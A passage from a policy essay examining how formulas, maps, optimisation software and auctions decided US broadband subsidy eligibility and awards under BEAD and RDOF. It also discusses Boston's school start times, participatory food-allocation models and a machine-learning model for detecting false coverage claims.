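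These findings are consistent if checking the formula involves two separate tasks. The first is arithmetic, which anyone can do by taking the May 2023 counts, adding up the unserved locations in the block groups that NTIA lists as high-cost, and dividing. The second is checking whether each block group belongs on the list, and for that an outsider needs to know what NTIA assumed about revenue and where the assumption came from. NTIA may still have the revenue numbers in its model, but without the original documents, nobody can readily show that they were sensible or that the agency used the ones it intended.

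An error in estimated revenue could change which areas count as high-cost. In a hypothetical example, a remote area costs $10,000 a home over the network's life, and 60 per cent of its homes would subscribe. A poorer area costs $8,500 a home, and 40 per cent would subscribe. If each subscriber brings in $9,000 over the same period, the net cost is $4,600 a home in the remote area and $4,900 in the poorer one. If each subscriber brings in only $6,000, the net costs are $6,400 and $6,100, so the remote area becomes the more expensive one. When the national average falls between the two net costs, only the more expensive area counts as high-cost, so which area adds to its state's grant depends on the revenue estimate.

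A uniform error in revenue would not change the list if the same share of homes subscribed everywhere, because it would raise or lower every area's cost and the average by the same amount. The missing records affect only a tenth of the programme and the exemption from matching funds.

The lapse does not look isolated. In April 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NTIA's Review of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program's Planning Requirements* found that NTIA also lacked complete and accurate documentation for its decisions on state plans. Landau and colleagues recommend keeping old versions of the software, but this would help only if the agency also kept the inputs and a record of who approved them.

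### Boston's school timetable

In 2017, families rejected a plan for new school start times that Boston's school district had proposed. Officials had set the plan's goals openly, and good records would not have prevented the rejection. A school bus in Boston can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times, so the timetable affects how many buses the city needs. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes*, describe the software they built for the district. It finds efficient bus routes, then uses information from them to estimate the transport cost of any set of start times. It then searches for a timetable that balances this cost against other goals, including later starts for high schools, because medical research links early starts with harm to teenagers' health.

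The new routes alone allowed Boston to run 50 fewer buses and saved $5 million a year. The district hoped that new start times would free more money for classrooms. In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved the first reform of start times in 30 years.

The timetable that followed would have changed start times at more than four in five schools. The share of high school students starting at 8 a.m. or later would have risen from about a quarter to more than nine in ten, but some primary schools would have begun at 7:15 a.m. Parents of young children protested that they could not rearrange their work and childcare around a school day that ended in the early afternoon, and the superintendent withdrew the plan within weeks. Some defenders replied that keeping the old timetable was also a choice, because it already gave white and better-off families more than their share of convenient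 times.

The software did roughly what officials had wanted. Few people object in principle to later mornings for teenagers and cheaper buses, but a parent could not have learned from those principles alone that their six-year-old would have to be at school by 7:15. Officials could have put a dollar value on disruption. Suppose one timetable saves $10 million a year and changes start times at 100 schools, while another saves $6 million a year and changes them at 30. The second is better if leaving a school's start time alone is worth more than about $57,000 a year ($4 million divided by 70 schools). A committee can debate that figure in public, preferably after seeing both timetables.

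### Letting affected people set the weights

Families in Boston could object once the timetable existed. Lee, Kusbit, Kahng and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried involving people earlier. They worked with a food charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers collect surplus food and take it to organisations that feed people. Somebody has to choose the recipient of each donation. Choosing the nearest organisation saves the volunteer a long drive, but one further away may serve a poorer neighbourhood.

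The participants were donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. Each built a model of their own priorities. They compared pairs of possible recipients, and software inferred from their choices how much they cared about distance, poverty and other factors. They could also write scoring rules directly. Each then chose the model that represented them best. When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings in a vote. The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count.

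Participants felt confident that the models reflected their beliefs, and they saw the process as fairer because they had taken part. The resulting algorithm distributed food better than before, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions. These results are encouraging, but the study involved a small group at one charity, most of whom already cared about its work. Residents of two towns competing for a fibre grant may be less generous with each other.

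Somebody also has to choose how to count the votes. *WeBuildAI* used a Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking. Suppose five models rank three food banks, with two points for first place and one for second. Three models rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins although most of the models put A first. If C then closes, A beats B three votes to two, although none of the models has changed how it ranks A against B. Nowak (2026) warns in *AllotNet* that a Borda count can even rank an option first when it harms a minority.

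Nowak proposes a different division of labour for humanitarian aid, in which people set the weights on seven criteria and software ranks households and queues them for human review. The software is not allowed to reject anyone. It passed all sixteen planned checks on 5.6 million simulated sessions, in which Nowak had hidden a known set of preferences for it to find. It has not yet learned from any real person's judgements, so the checks cannot show whether people affected by aid decisions would accept its rankings. The ban on rejection may also protect people less than it seems to, because if there is money for 1,000 households, the household ranked 1,001st gets nothing even if nobody rejects it.

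### Whether the goal matters more than single cases

BEAD and Boston both suggest that the person who sets the goal has more power than the person who reviews individual results. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) helps test part of this claim by comparing two simple rules for allocating a scarce resource among people whom an agency has sorted into categories of need. Under a ranked rule, the agency serves everyone in the top category, then moves to the next, until the money runs out. People in the category where it runs out all have the same chance of being served. Under a weighted rule, each category gets a fixed share of the budget, and a person's chance is the number of grants in that share divided by the number of people in the category, capped at 100 per cent.

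An invented example has 100 hill homes and 100 valley homes. The top category contains 60 hill homes, the middle one 30 hill and 70 valley homes, and the bottom one 10 hill and 30 valley homes. Under the weighted rule, the top, middle and bottom categories get 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the grants. The table shows the share of each group that can expect a grant.

| Grants available | Ranked rule: hill | Ranked rule: valley | Weighted rule: hill | Weighted rule: valley |
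|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 28% | 64% | 36% |
| 70 | 63% | 7% | 45% | 25% |
| 61 | 60% | 0.7% | 39% | 22% |

Under the weighted rule, a hill home is always about 1.8 times as likely as a valley home to get a grant. Under the ranked rule, it is 2.6 times as likely when there are 100 grants and 86 times as likely when there are 61. Moon and Guha prove that, in general, the relative gap under a ranked rule can grow without limit as resources shrink. The gap in percentage points, however, can shrink. With only 30 grants, 30 per cent of hill homes and no valley homes would get one, a gap of 30 points, compared with 44 points when there were 100 grants. An agency that reported only the gap in points could claim that the two groups had moved closer together.

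Every home in this example is in the right category, so a reviewer who checked all 200 files would correct nothing, and the valley would still lose nearly all its grants. Only someone with power over the rule or the budget could change that. The budget matters at least as much as the rule here, since funding 100 grants instead of 61 under the ranked rule would help the valley more than switching rules and keeping 61. Moon and Guha therefore warn against treating efficient prioritisation as a way of "doing more with less".

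But the model assumes that the agency sorts everyone correctly, and agencies often do not, so it cannot show that single cases matter less in practice. Nowak describes a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest 29 per cent of people. The goal was clear, but in the rural evaluation the programme missed 53 per cent of those it was meant to reach. Better data might have found some of them, though changing the goal would not. A conventional means test would have missed about 37 per cent, but it needed a register of households that Togo did not have.

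The choice of rule also determines how much correcting a home's category changes its chance of a grant. Suppose there are 61 grants and an official finds that one valley home in the middle category belongs in the top one. Under the ranked rule, its chance rises from 1 per cent to certainty, and the other homes in the middle category lose their chance at the one grant left for them. Under the weighted rule, its chance rises from 18 to 50 per cent. A legislature that chooses the ranked rule therefore gives more power to whoever assigns the categories, and in BEAD the first assignment is whether a home counts as unserved.

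## Who decides which homes lack broadband

States start from the FCC's National Broadband Map when they decide which homes can receive BEAD money. Internet providers supply most of the information on that map. The FCC and the states can correct a provider's claim, but they often depend on someone else to notice the error and prove it.

### How the map is made

The FCC used to collect coverage data by postal code and later by census block, the smallest area in US statistics. A company could report a whole block as covered when it served only part of it, so the figures exaggerated coverage, especially in rural areas. In 2020 Congress ordered a map of individual buildings, and the FCC published the first version in November 2022. In *Red is Sus* (2024), Nabi, Ritter and colleagues explain how the map works and test a program for finding false entries.

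The map starts from the Fabric, a list of every building that could receive broadband, compiled by a private company called CostQuest. Providers can report service only at buildings on the list. Anyone can point out a missing building, and CostQuest and the FCC revise the list every six months. CostQuest's licence lets researchers publish results from the list only for whole counties.

Every six months, each provider reports to the FCC the locations where it offers service or could install it within ten business days. For each location, it gives the technology, the highest speed it advertises and whether latency is at most 100 milliseconds, though the FCC does not define how to measure latency. The provider also chooses how to determine its coverage. One company may model how far its radio signal travels, while another lists its customers' addresses. Nabi and colleagues found that some companies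 still reported whole census blocks, which the FCC forbids. Others gave almost identical explanations of their methods, apparently because they had hired the same consultants.

FCC staff check these reports and sometimes audit them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in April 2025 that the FCC formally document how it does this. The FCC agreed and has taken some steps, but the recommendation was still open in June 2026. In May 2026 the FCC adopted an order that speeds up corrections. According to an FCC fact sheet on the draft order, the system will automatically remove coverage that fails a check, without waiting for the provider to update its data.

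The Senate has also passed a bill that would make the FCC do a major review of the mapping system. In POTs and PANs' *Senate Passes Bill for Broadband Mapping* (2026), Doug Dawson, the consultant who criticised the SpaceX deal, called this "too little, too late" because states are already awarding BEAD grants.

### From a map entry to a grant

Suppose a farmhouse gets 8 megabits per second over an old telephone line. If no company reports anything faster, the house is unserved and has priority for BEAD money. If a wireless company reports speeds of 50 megabits down and 10 up, the house becomes underserved, still eligible but with lower priority. If the company reports 100 down and 20 up, the house counts as served and gets nothing, even if the company would refuse to connect the family. The company's report stands unless a check or a challenge removes it.

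A house with no service can also be ineligible because it is due to be connected under another programme. This rule prevents the government from paying twice, but it leaves the household without service if the other project fails. GAO's *Broadband Deployment* (2026) found that defaults in the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund had affected nearly 2 million of about 5.2 million planned locations. Most of the defaults happened before 6 June 2025, the date NTIA used to settle eligibility for BEAD. Eight companies announced defaults after that date, too late for the affected homes to be included in BEAD's main round.

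Agencies record these promises on a separate Broadband Funding Map, and GAO found errors in its data. The map showed 32 planned locations for one Department of Agriculture project whose approved application listed 189, and a single location for another that should have shown 48 households. Agencies had also used the same data field in different ways. The FCC fixed specific errors that GAO found and improved its checks, and the Department of Agriculture planned to finish reviewing its location counts later in 2026.

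GAO also looked for overlapping projects and found two apparent cases. The agencies had already corrected one, and the rules allowed the other. Wrong project totals make it hard to compare what programmes achieve for their money, but they probably matter less to a household than a false claim that its home has service.

### Challenging the federal map

Anyone can challenge a provider's claim on the federal map. A resident who disputes the entry for one home only has to describe the problem online. A local government or state office that disputes the entries for many homes at once must provide specific evidence for each. The FCC does not consider speed tests sufficient for these bulk challenges, so the challenger may need to find out where the company's cables run.

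The provider has 60 days to concede or dispute the challenge. If it disputes, the two sides have another 60 days to agree. If they fail, the FCC has 90 days to make a final decision. A case can therefore take seven months, although the map can change within two weeks if the provider concedes immediately.

Challengers disputed about 3.6 million entries on the first version of the map between November 2022 and November 2023, according to Nabi and colleagues. They succeeded in 69 per cent of cases:

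| Outcome | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Provider conceded | 1,408,171 | 39% |
| Provider changed its reported service | 814,432 | 22% |
| FCC ruled for the challenger | 276,409 | 8% |
| Challenger withdrew | 533,494 | 15% |
| FCC ruled for the provider | 590,976 | 16% |

Providers conceded most of the successful challenges. When the FCC had to rule, challengers won only 32 per cent of the time, perhaps because providers had already given up their weakest claims. Challengers chose entries they expected to defeat, so the overall success rate of 69 per cent does not show how much of the map was wrong.

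Ten states accounted for about 90 per cent of the challenges, while many others had fewer than a thousand each. States had a financial reason to file, because each unserved home they found increased their share of BEAD money. Virginia's campaign raised its allocation by more than $250 million. The next major version of the map attracted just over a hundredth as many challenges. NTIA divided the money soon after that version appeared, so states had much less to gain by filing.

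Small communities had the same incentive but fewer staff. GAO interviewed 12 participants in federal broadband programmes and eight other organisations, and three from each group said the bulk process was too burdensome. One participant already had digital coverage maps but gave up because it would have had to submit separate information for each home. FCC officials replied that some evidence, such as a picture of equipment that a company has not installed, can support challenges at several homes.

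GAO cautions that its interviews do not represent everyone, but challenges were concentrated in ten states, which also suggests that many places lacked the means or motive to file. GAO recommended that the FCC work directly with smaller communities and providers, and the FCC agreed. The FCC had already published a notice asking for comments, but one participant told GAO that small providers may not see such notices.

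### Challenging a state's BEAD list

Each state had to run another challenge process before it could award BEAD money. NTIA's *BEAD Challenge Process Policy Notice* divides this process into eleven phases. In the main phases, the state copied the list of eligible homes from the federal map, removed those that another programme had promised to connect, and heard challenges to the remaining list. The state ruled on each challenge, but NTIA could reverse its decision. The state then had to publish the final list at least 60 days before allocating grants.

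Alabama's *BEAD Challenge Process Resource Guide*, from ADECA, lists local and tribal governments, nonprofits and providers as the groups that could file challenges. Residents had to rely on one of these groups, which mattered when a provider had exaggerated its speeds. Dawson explains in POTs and PANs' *New BEAD* that a local government had to find the provider's customers and persuade them to run a complicated series of speed tests at set times. He calls this "largely unachievable", particularly in the time allowed. It would be hardest where the service was so poor that few people had bought it.

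Santorelli and Karras (2025) compiled the states' final lists in *The U.S. Digital Divide Has Narrowed by At Least 59% Since 2023*. The number of eligible homes had fallen by 59 per cent since NTIA divided the money, and by 84 per cent in South Carolina. They attribute the decline to new construction and to promises under other programmes, so it cannot be used to work out how many BEAD challenges succeeded.

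Santorelli and Karras consider the lists the most accurate record yet of US broadband. Dawson thinks the process wrongly excluded many homes. He cites estimates of at least a million and guesses that the true number could exceed two million, which would be more than half as many homes as BEAD now plans to connect. He bases his guess on work in about twenty counties, and counties that hire a broadband consultant may have worse problems than most. The lists could be the most accurate so far and still contain many errors, and NTIA has accepted that some exclusions were wrong.

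### The lists sent out in November 2026

Besides homes affected by defaults, NTIA's new funding round covers homes that earlier challenges wrongly removed and homes that appeared on newer versions of the map, according to Route Fifty's *States can spend leftover BEAD funds to connect missed locations, NTIA says* (2026). NTIA said more than 5,000 locations in Alaska alone could qualify.

NTIA had planned to send the lists in early September. In October, the head of Arkansas's broadband office thought NTIA was waiting for the FCC's June coverage data, according to *NTIA Still Finalizing Eligible Locations for New BEAD Round* (Neenan, 2026). NTIA sent the lists on 6 November, Neenan later reported, citing two state officials.

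According to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026), a state has 30 days to review its list and another seven to publish it. Local governments, nonprofits and providers then have 30 days to file challenges, and the state has 30 days to rule on them. If a state took all 97 days from 6 November, it would finish ruling around 11 February 2027. The filing period would run from mid-December until about 12 January, so a small county would have to do much of its work over Christmas.

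The timetable matters less to a family whose home is missing from the list, because challengers can only ask the state to remove homes that already have service. A nonprofit that finds an eligible home missing cannot use a challenge to add it. The new process also removes the chance to rebut a challenge, so if a provider falsely claims to serve a listed home, the state has to detect the error without a formal reply from anyone who knows the house. These rules save time and help prevent the government from paying for a second network, but they make it easier to wrongly exclude a home than to wrongly include one.

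### A model for finding false claims

A county with two staff members cannot investigate every claim, so it would help to know which are likely to be false. Nabi and colleagues, computer scientists at Virginia Tech, trained a model to estimate this from the first version of the map, which showed coverage in June 2022.

Nobody had a reliable national record of where service existed, so the team assembled examples from other evidence. They divided the country into hexagons of about half a square kilometre and defined a claim as one provider offering one technology in one hexagon. They labelled a claim true if it had survived a challenge and false if a challenge had defeated it. They also labelled a claim false if the provider had dropped it from a later version of the map without a published challenge.

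These sources supplied many false claims but too few true ones, so the team added claims that speed tests suggested were true. They looked for hexagons where devices that had run tests with Ookla, a speed-testing company, outnumbered buildings. They added a provider's claim there if tests from another service, M-Lab, could have come from that provider's network. They ignored the speeds because a slow result may only mean that the customer has a cheap plan or poor wifi. The finished set had about 750,000 claims from 911 providers. Of these, 51 per cent came from challenges, 22 per cent from dropped claims and 27 per cent from speed tests.

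For each claim, the model used the advertised speeds and delay, the hexagon's state and position, and the share of its buildings that the provider claimed. It also used the number of nearby speed tests and a numerical summary of the provider's written explanation of its methods. The team chose XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier ones, partly because its results are easier to interpret than those of many other methods. Speed-test counts had the most influence, and the model tended to flag claims as suspicious where people had run few tests.

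The team measured the model's accuracy by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.99 on claims the team had set aside at random, 0.98 on six states left out of training, and 0.92 on claims where the FCC had made the final decision.

The 0.92 from the test against FCC rulings is probably the best guide to how the model would perform in a real dispute. The team used speed-test counts both to label more than a quarter of the claims and as an input to the model, so the model could score well partly by learning the labelling rule. The FCC's rulings do not have this problem. In that test, the FCC had rejected about 22 per cent of the claims that the model passed as valid.

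Accuracy also varied by state. The model made no errors in the sample from Idaho but got about a fifth of Virginia's claims wrong, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of speed tests there. In Nebraska it was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, but about 90 per cent of the claims in that sample were false, so a program that called every claim false would also have looked accurate.

The team also tested the model on a known deception. Jefferson County Cable, a small provider, had claimed to serve homes outside its area so that BEAD would not fund a competitor where it hoped to expand. After the company accidentally admitted this in an email to a competitor, the FCC took action and eventually fined it. Trained without data from nearby states, the model flagged most of the false area and accepted most of the area the company actually served. This suggests the model could have found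 the deception without the email, though one case cannot show how often it would succeed. The researchers did not name other providers whose claims looked suspicious, and they advised against using the model for enforcement.

The model could not detect whether a provider had exaggerated its speeds, which was the complaint in 43 per cent of challenges. Its results also describe an earlier version of the map, which has changed many times since 2022. A current language model could read a provider's explanation and identify, for example, that the provider had reported whole census blocks.

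An essay from within the FCC, summarised in Benton Institute's *The Case for Using Algorithms to Validate Broadband Data*, proposes automatically comparing providers' reports with their own advertisements. Dawson has suggested that NTIA buy Ookla's full database and compare it with the speeds that providers claim. The FCC's 2026 order automates the removal of coverage that has already failed a check, but it does not use a learned model to choose which claims to check.

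### Learning from the places that complained

A model trained on past challenges may learn where people filed challenges as well as where providers made false claims. The Virginia Tech model tended to rate claims in Illinois and Michigan as more likely to be false than claims in Iowa. Providers in Illinois and Michigan may have reported less accurately, or challengers there may have been more active.

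The score of 0.98 on unfamiliar states is somewhat reassuring, but the team could test only labeled claims, which numbered about 750,000 compared with roughly 13 million claims nationwide. A town with no challenges and few speed tests contributed little to either the training or the test.

The larger problem may be that false claims are much rarer outside the training data. Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of true ones. If half the claims in its test are false, 90 per cent of its flags are correct. If 5 per cent of claims nationwide are false, 1,000 claims include 50 false ones. The model catches 45 of them but also flags 95 true claims, so only about a third of its flags are correct.

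People in poor neighbourhoods run fewer speed tests, which adds another difficulty. The researchers expect their model to flag providers in these areas too often, although they think some extra scrutiny may be justified because other studies have found worse coverage and prices there. An agency could check the model's accuracy by inspecting a random sample of homes, including some in towns where no one has complained, and then use the results to retrain it. The agency would have to pay for many visits to homes where nothing was wrong.

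### Providers, models and residents

Providers, models and residents tend to make different mistakes, and the cost of correcting them falls on different people.

| Source of the facts | Typical errors | Cost of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Claims homes it does not serve or speeds it cannot deliver | Small if the provider concedes; otherwise up to seven months, with evidence for each home in a bulk challenge |
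| Agency model | Flags true claims and misses false ones, especially where data are scarce | An inspection for each flag, and retraining if the same error recurs |
| Resident | Blames the provider for poor wifi or a cheap plan | Small for one home, but large for a county that must collect many reports |

The provider knows most about its own network but also has the clearest reason to mislead. A resident may know that a company refused to connect the house, but cannot easily tell whether it would refuse the neighbours too. A model can be used to check every claim in the country, but a single mistake in its design could affect thousands of homes before anyone noticed.

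These differences favour using a model to choose which homes to inspect. Suppose each inspection in the example above costs $50. Finding one false claim by inspecting homes at random would take 20 visits, or $1,000. Inspecting only the 140 flagged homes would cost $7,000 and find 45 false claims, at about $156 each. Letting the model remove claims automatically would save the $7,000 but delete 95 true claims along with the 45 false ones, and the government might then pay to build networks where service already exists.

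The agency could also ask the provider to prove a flagged claim. This seems fairer than asking a resident to disprove it, because a company that really serves a house can often show a customer's bill or install a connection, while a resident may have to investigate the company's network. It would still burden small rural providers, some of which have few staff to respond.

The FCC already faces a version of this problem when a provider wants to restore coverage it has lost from the map. *Establishing the Digital Opportunity Data Collection* (FCC, 2024) clarified that the provider must submit detailed data, and the agency opened a process for such requests in May 2026. *Industry Wants More Changes to FCC's Broadband Data Collection* (Casper, 2026) reported that by August, trade groups were sharply divided over how difficult restoring coverage should be. A provider can restore a false claim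 and block a grant again if the process is too easy, but an honest company may see the government pay a competitor to serve its customers if the process is too hard.

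## How projects are chosen and who can overrule the result

Once a state knew which homes were eligible for BEAD money, it had to choose companies to serve them. Using a rule to pick the cheapest bids can be quick, but someone still has to judge whether the bidders can deliver. In an earlier programme, the FCC left most of that judgement until after the bidding, and many homes waited years longer for broadband.

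### The auction of 2020

The FCC held the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund auction in October and November 2020, with up to $16 billion to pay out over ten years. It used a cost model to set the most it would pay for each area, called the reserve price. In each round it announced a lower percentage of that price, and companies decided whether they would still serve the area. A company offering a slower network had to accept less. For example, when the percentage was 70 and the reserve price was $100,000 a year, a company promising gigabit speeds would get $70,000 and one promising 100 megabits per second would get $50,000. Once the total requested fit within the budget, any area with one remaining bidder went to that bidder. The price kept falling in areas where rivals remained.

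The 180 winning bidders asked for $9.2 billion, far below the budget, to serve about 5.2 million locations, or roughly $1,800 per location. The FCC had examined the bidders only briefly before the bidding, and afterward it asked the winners for detailed technical and financial plans.

The largest winner was LTD Broadband, a small wireless company that had promised fibre and won $1.32 billion for about 528,000 locations in 15 states. SpaceX's satellite service, Starlink, won $886 million for about 643,000 locations in 35 states. In August 2022, some 20 months after the auction, the FCC rejected both. It concluded that LTD could not reasonably build a network of that size, and it doubted that Starlink would deliver the promised speeds, partly because speed tests showed its service slowing. The commissioners upheld the Starlink decision in December 2023 by three votes to two. The dissenters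 objected that the company did not have to deliver those speeds until 2025.

After its review, the FCC withheld $2.2 billion, nearly a quarter of the winning total, from two bidders it did not trust to deliver. But people at almost 1.2 million locations had by then waited 20 months for networks that the programme would never fund. Many of the other winners later defaulted. Doug Dawson writes in POTs and PANs' *BEAD Cost Caps* that the auction's awards also carved rural areas into "Swiss cheese", which makes it expensive for another company to serve the homes in between.

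### The cheapest combination of projects

Under NTIA's June 2025 notice for BEAD, each state must accept the combination of projects with the lowest total cost to the programme. A project's cost to the programme is the subsidy the company requests, which excludes whatever the company contributes itself. A company that can contribute a lot of its own money can therefore beat a rival whose network is cheaper to build.

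As mathematics, the state has to choose a value for each bid, *x*, which is 1 if it accepts the bid and 0 if it does not. If *c* is the subsidy that a bid requests, the task is to

minimise *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ

on the condition that, for every eligible location, the *x* values of the bids that include it add up to exactly 1. The condition means that one accepted bid covers each home, so the state neither leaves a home out nor pays for it twice.

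Suppose one company asks $200,000 to serve area A, another asks $500,000 to serve area B, and a third asks $600,000 to serve both. The joint bid wins because the separate bids total $700,000. It costs the state $100,000 more than serving B alone, so the state effectively adds A for half of what the first company asked.

The result for A also depends on the bids for B. If someone offers to serve B for $390,000, the separate bids total $590,000 and the joint bid loses. Families in A might then get fibre instead of satellite, or the reverse, even though no bid for their own area has changed. An official explaining the award to them would have to discuss the bids for B.

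The notice also lets companies leave out homes they consider too expensive to serve. Suppose a fibre company would charge $300,000 to serve 100 homes but only $240,000 if it could skip the two most remote. If a satellite company will serve those two for $1,000 each, the state pays $242,000 and saves $58,000. This is sensible for the programme, but the two families get satellite service instead of the fibre their neighbours receive.

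### Bids within 15 per cent of the lowest

If a competing bid for the same general area has a cost per location within 15 per cent of the lowest, the state must also compare the two bids on grounds other than cost. With a lowest bid of $1,500 per location, the limit is $1,725, so a bid of $1,800 does not get this further comparison even if its network is much faster.

The notice allows three secondary criteria: how soon the company commits to offering service, how capable its network is, and whether the state had provisionally chosen the company in an earlier round. Each state decides how much weight to give them, but it may no longer give points for affordable prices, labour practices, open access to the network or coordination with local and tribal governments.

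The band gives states some freedom to pay for quality. If the $1,700 bid wins in an area with 1,000 homes, the state spends $200,000 more than the minimum. But the band rarely lets fibre bids compete with satellite bids, because satellite bids are so much lower. POTs and PANs reports that most satellite bids in Tennessee were at most a tenth of the fibre bids, and Dawson estimates them at about $400 to $600 per location. A satellite bid of $500 sets a limit of $575, far below a fibre bid of $5,000.

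Bauer objects that the rule counts only the subsidy needed now. Fibre is expensive to install but fairly cheap to upgrade, while wireless and satellite networks may need much more spending to reach higher speeds. Suppose a fibre project needs $3,000 a home today and $300 in ten years, and a wireless project needs $1,500 today and $3,000 in ten years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the fibre project costs about $3,180 in today's money and the wireless project about $3,340. The wireless project still wins under BEAD because the state compares only the initial $1,500 and $3,000.

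The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 8 per cent a year, the wireless project becomes cheaper, at about $2,890 against $3,140. Bauer also accepts that upgrades may not need a public subsidy. Asking for costs over 14 years, as he suggests, would still have given states useful information, though they had only 90 days to run the whole round.

Bauer also worries that a single round of sealed bids rewards companies for promising too much. A company that only has to return its grant if it fails risks little by bidding low. Bauer estimates that being unconnected costs a household at least $1,800 to $2,400 a year. If a company takes $1,000 for a home and defaults after two years, the household has lost $3,600 to $4,800, so repaying the grant covers less than a third of the harm. He therefore recommends penalties that include some of the household's loss. These would make bids more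 reliable but might also deter small companies that intend to deliver. SpaceX later gave up its grants partly to avoid default penalties.

### What counts as a priority project

States had much more influence at an earlier step, when they decided which bids qualified as "priority" projects. Congress told states to prefer these projects, and the June 2025 notice applies the cost comparison only after that decision. A priority project must offer download speeds of at least 100 megabits per second, upload speeds of at least 20, and a delay of at most 100 milliseconds. It must also "easily scale" to meet future needs and support newer wireless services. If the $5,000 fibre bid is a priority project and the $500 satellite bid is not, fibre can win at ten times the price, unless the state or NTIA considers the cost excessive.

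A state must decide whether a particular network could meet the standard in a particular area, using documents the applicant supplies, and may not reject a whole technology. A satellite project could therefore qualify on open plains but fail in a forested valley. Broadband Breakfast's *States Revise Tentative BEAD Awards* (2025) reports that several states said they had considered tree cover and mountains, which can block or weaken a wireless signal.

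StateScoop's *Varying state readings of new BEAD guidance is driving where vendors bid* shows that these interpretations influenced who applied. Tennessee and Texas stressed low cost, and satellite companies bid heavily there. Starlink bid on nearly every eligible location in Texas. Vermont and Virginia said they would consider technical merits as well as cost, and received more varied applications. Jennifer Hickerson, a consultant at Baker Tilly, thought the emphasis on lowest cost discouraged some companies from applying. A state that seemed to be following a neutral rule could therefore have fewer fibre bids to choose from before scoring began.

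Results differed widely between states. Virginia proposed fibre for 81 per cent of its locations, and West Virginia for 94 per cent. Colorado had first planned about 70 per cent fibre but ended up with about 50 per cent satellite, according to Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA's BEAD 'Benefit of the Bargain' Rule*, a law firm's note to investors. Terrain and the number of companies available locally must explain some of this variation, so the figures don't show how much each state's interpretation mattered. West Virginia is mountainous, however, and a strict reading of "priority" was probably easy to defend there.

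Dawson describes the priority test as a loophole that state offices used "aggressively" to keep fibre. This is a little unfair to the states, because Congress set the preference for priority projects and NTIA's notice repeats it. SpaceX, by contrast, complained that its bids were so low that Virginia and Louisiana should have given it many more locations.

NTIA could decide such disputes. The notice lets it reverse a state's priority decision if the decision is "unreasonable", and reject a project, or the connection to a single home, if the cost is excessive. NTIA declined to set a national limit on cost, but it cited Nevada as an example of what it would not accept. Nevada had set its own limit at $200,000 per location, and its earlier plan included 24 areas that cost $100,000 or more per home.

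### The cost check of autumn 2025

States submitted their new plans by September 2025 and then learned how NTIA would judge excessive cost. Broadband Breakfast's *How NTIA is Asking States to Revise BEAD Plans* (2025) described the method, citing two unnamed people familiar with it. NTIA compared each proposed project area with a model of what broadband should cost in that state. The model used data from CostQuest, which compiles the list of buildings for the federal map.

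The thresholds were percentiles, so an area at the 65th percentile costs more per location than 65 per cent of the areas in the model. The two people said that states had to justify in writing any area above the 65th percentile and negotiate the price down for any area above the 85th. Above a third threshold, the state would have to seek new bids and award the area to the lowest bidder, with no preference for priority projects. One put this threshold at 1.15 times the 85th percentile price, while the other said it was unclear.

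Within two weeks Minnesota gave official support to much of this account. Broadband Breakfast reported the figures that the state's broadband office had sent to local groups:

| Cost per location in Minnesota | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | No special justification |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | Written justification |
| $20,000 to $23,000 | Negotiation down to $20,000, unless there were "extraordinary circumstances" |
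| Above $23,000 | Renegotiation within three days |

The highest threshold is exactly 1.15 times the one below it, as one of the unnamed sources had said. Minnesota did not describe its figures as percentiles, so the unnamed sources are still the only evidence for the 65th and 85th percentiles. They are also the only evidence that priority projects would lose their preference.

Dawson gave a different account, in which NTIA set one cost cap for each state and acted on projects above 65 and 85 per cent of it. Minnesota's figures do not fit this, because if $10,000 were 65 per cent of a cap, 85 per cent would be about $13,100, not $20,000. The percentile version is more convincing. It also seems stricter than it first sounds, because even if every company bid exactly what the model predicted, about 15 per cent of areas would be above the 85th percentile and would have to cut their prices. An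 area's percentile shows how expensive it is relative to other areas, but not whether anyone has overcharged.

A statewide threshold is also the same for mountains and flat land. A fibre project at $21,000 a home might be good value in the mountains, while one at $12,000 might be poor value on flat land. Dawson recalls that Minnesota once used a different average cost for each county, which would have reduced this problem.

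Dawson was more concerned about homes that the map lists as served. Suppose a company must spend $720,000 to run fibre past 60 homes. If all 60 are eligible, the cost is $12,000 per home, and a written justification is enough in Minnesota. If only 30 are eligible, the cost is $24,000 per eligible home, which exceeds the highest threshold. Dawson hoped that NTIA had allowed for this but did not know. The marketing consultant Doug Adams, who obtained a spreadsheet of the thresholds, worried that the model used an outdated list of buildings.

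Christopher Mitchell, who runs a community broadband project at the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, called the thresholds a "secret cost cap". He said states had three days to get a bidder below the cap before having to reopen negotiations with every applicant. An apparent NTIA memo titled "Debunking Lies", which Adams posted online, called reports of a price cap inaccurate. It said the agency used data for each state to find unreasonably expensive projects, and that asking existing bidders for their "best and final offer" was not another bidding round. NTIA did not send the memo to Broadband Breakfast or answer its questions.

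Both sides have a point. NTIA never set a single national cap, and the June notice had openly reserved the power to reject excessive costs. But a company in Minnesota that asked for $24,000 a home had to lower its price or risk losing the award, which had much the same effect as a cap. States also learned the numbers only after choosing their winners. In Telecompetitor's *What BEAD frontrunner states tell us about the federal award approval process*, a Nebraska official later said that NTIA had given the state guidance on "limits of funding per location". Some companies there withdrew because they could not meet the federal guidelines.

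The thresholds could have served the same purpose with fewer complaints if NTIA had published them in June. Companies might then have raised their bids to just below each threshold, which is one reason to keep such numbers private. An agency that keeps them private should still be able to show afterwards how it chose them.

### How much the federal review changed

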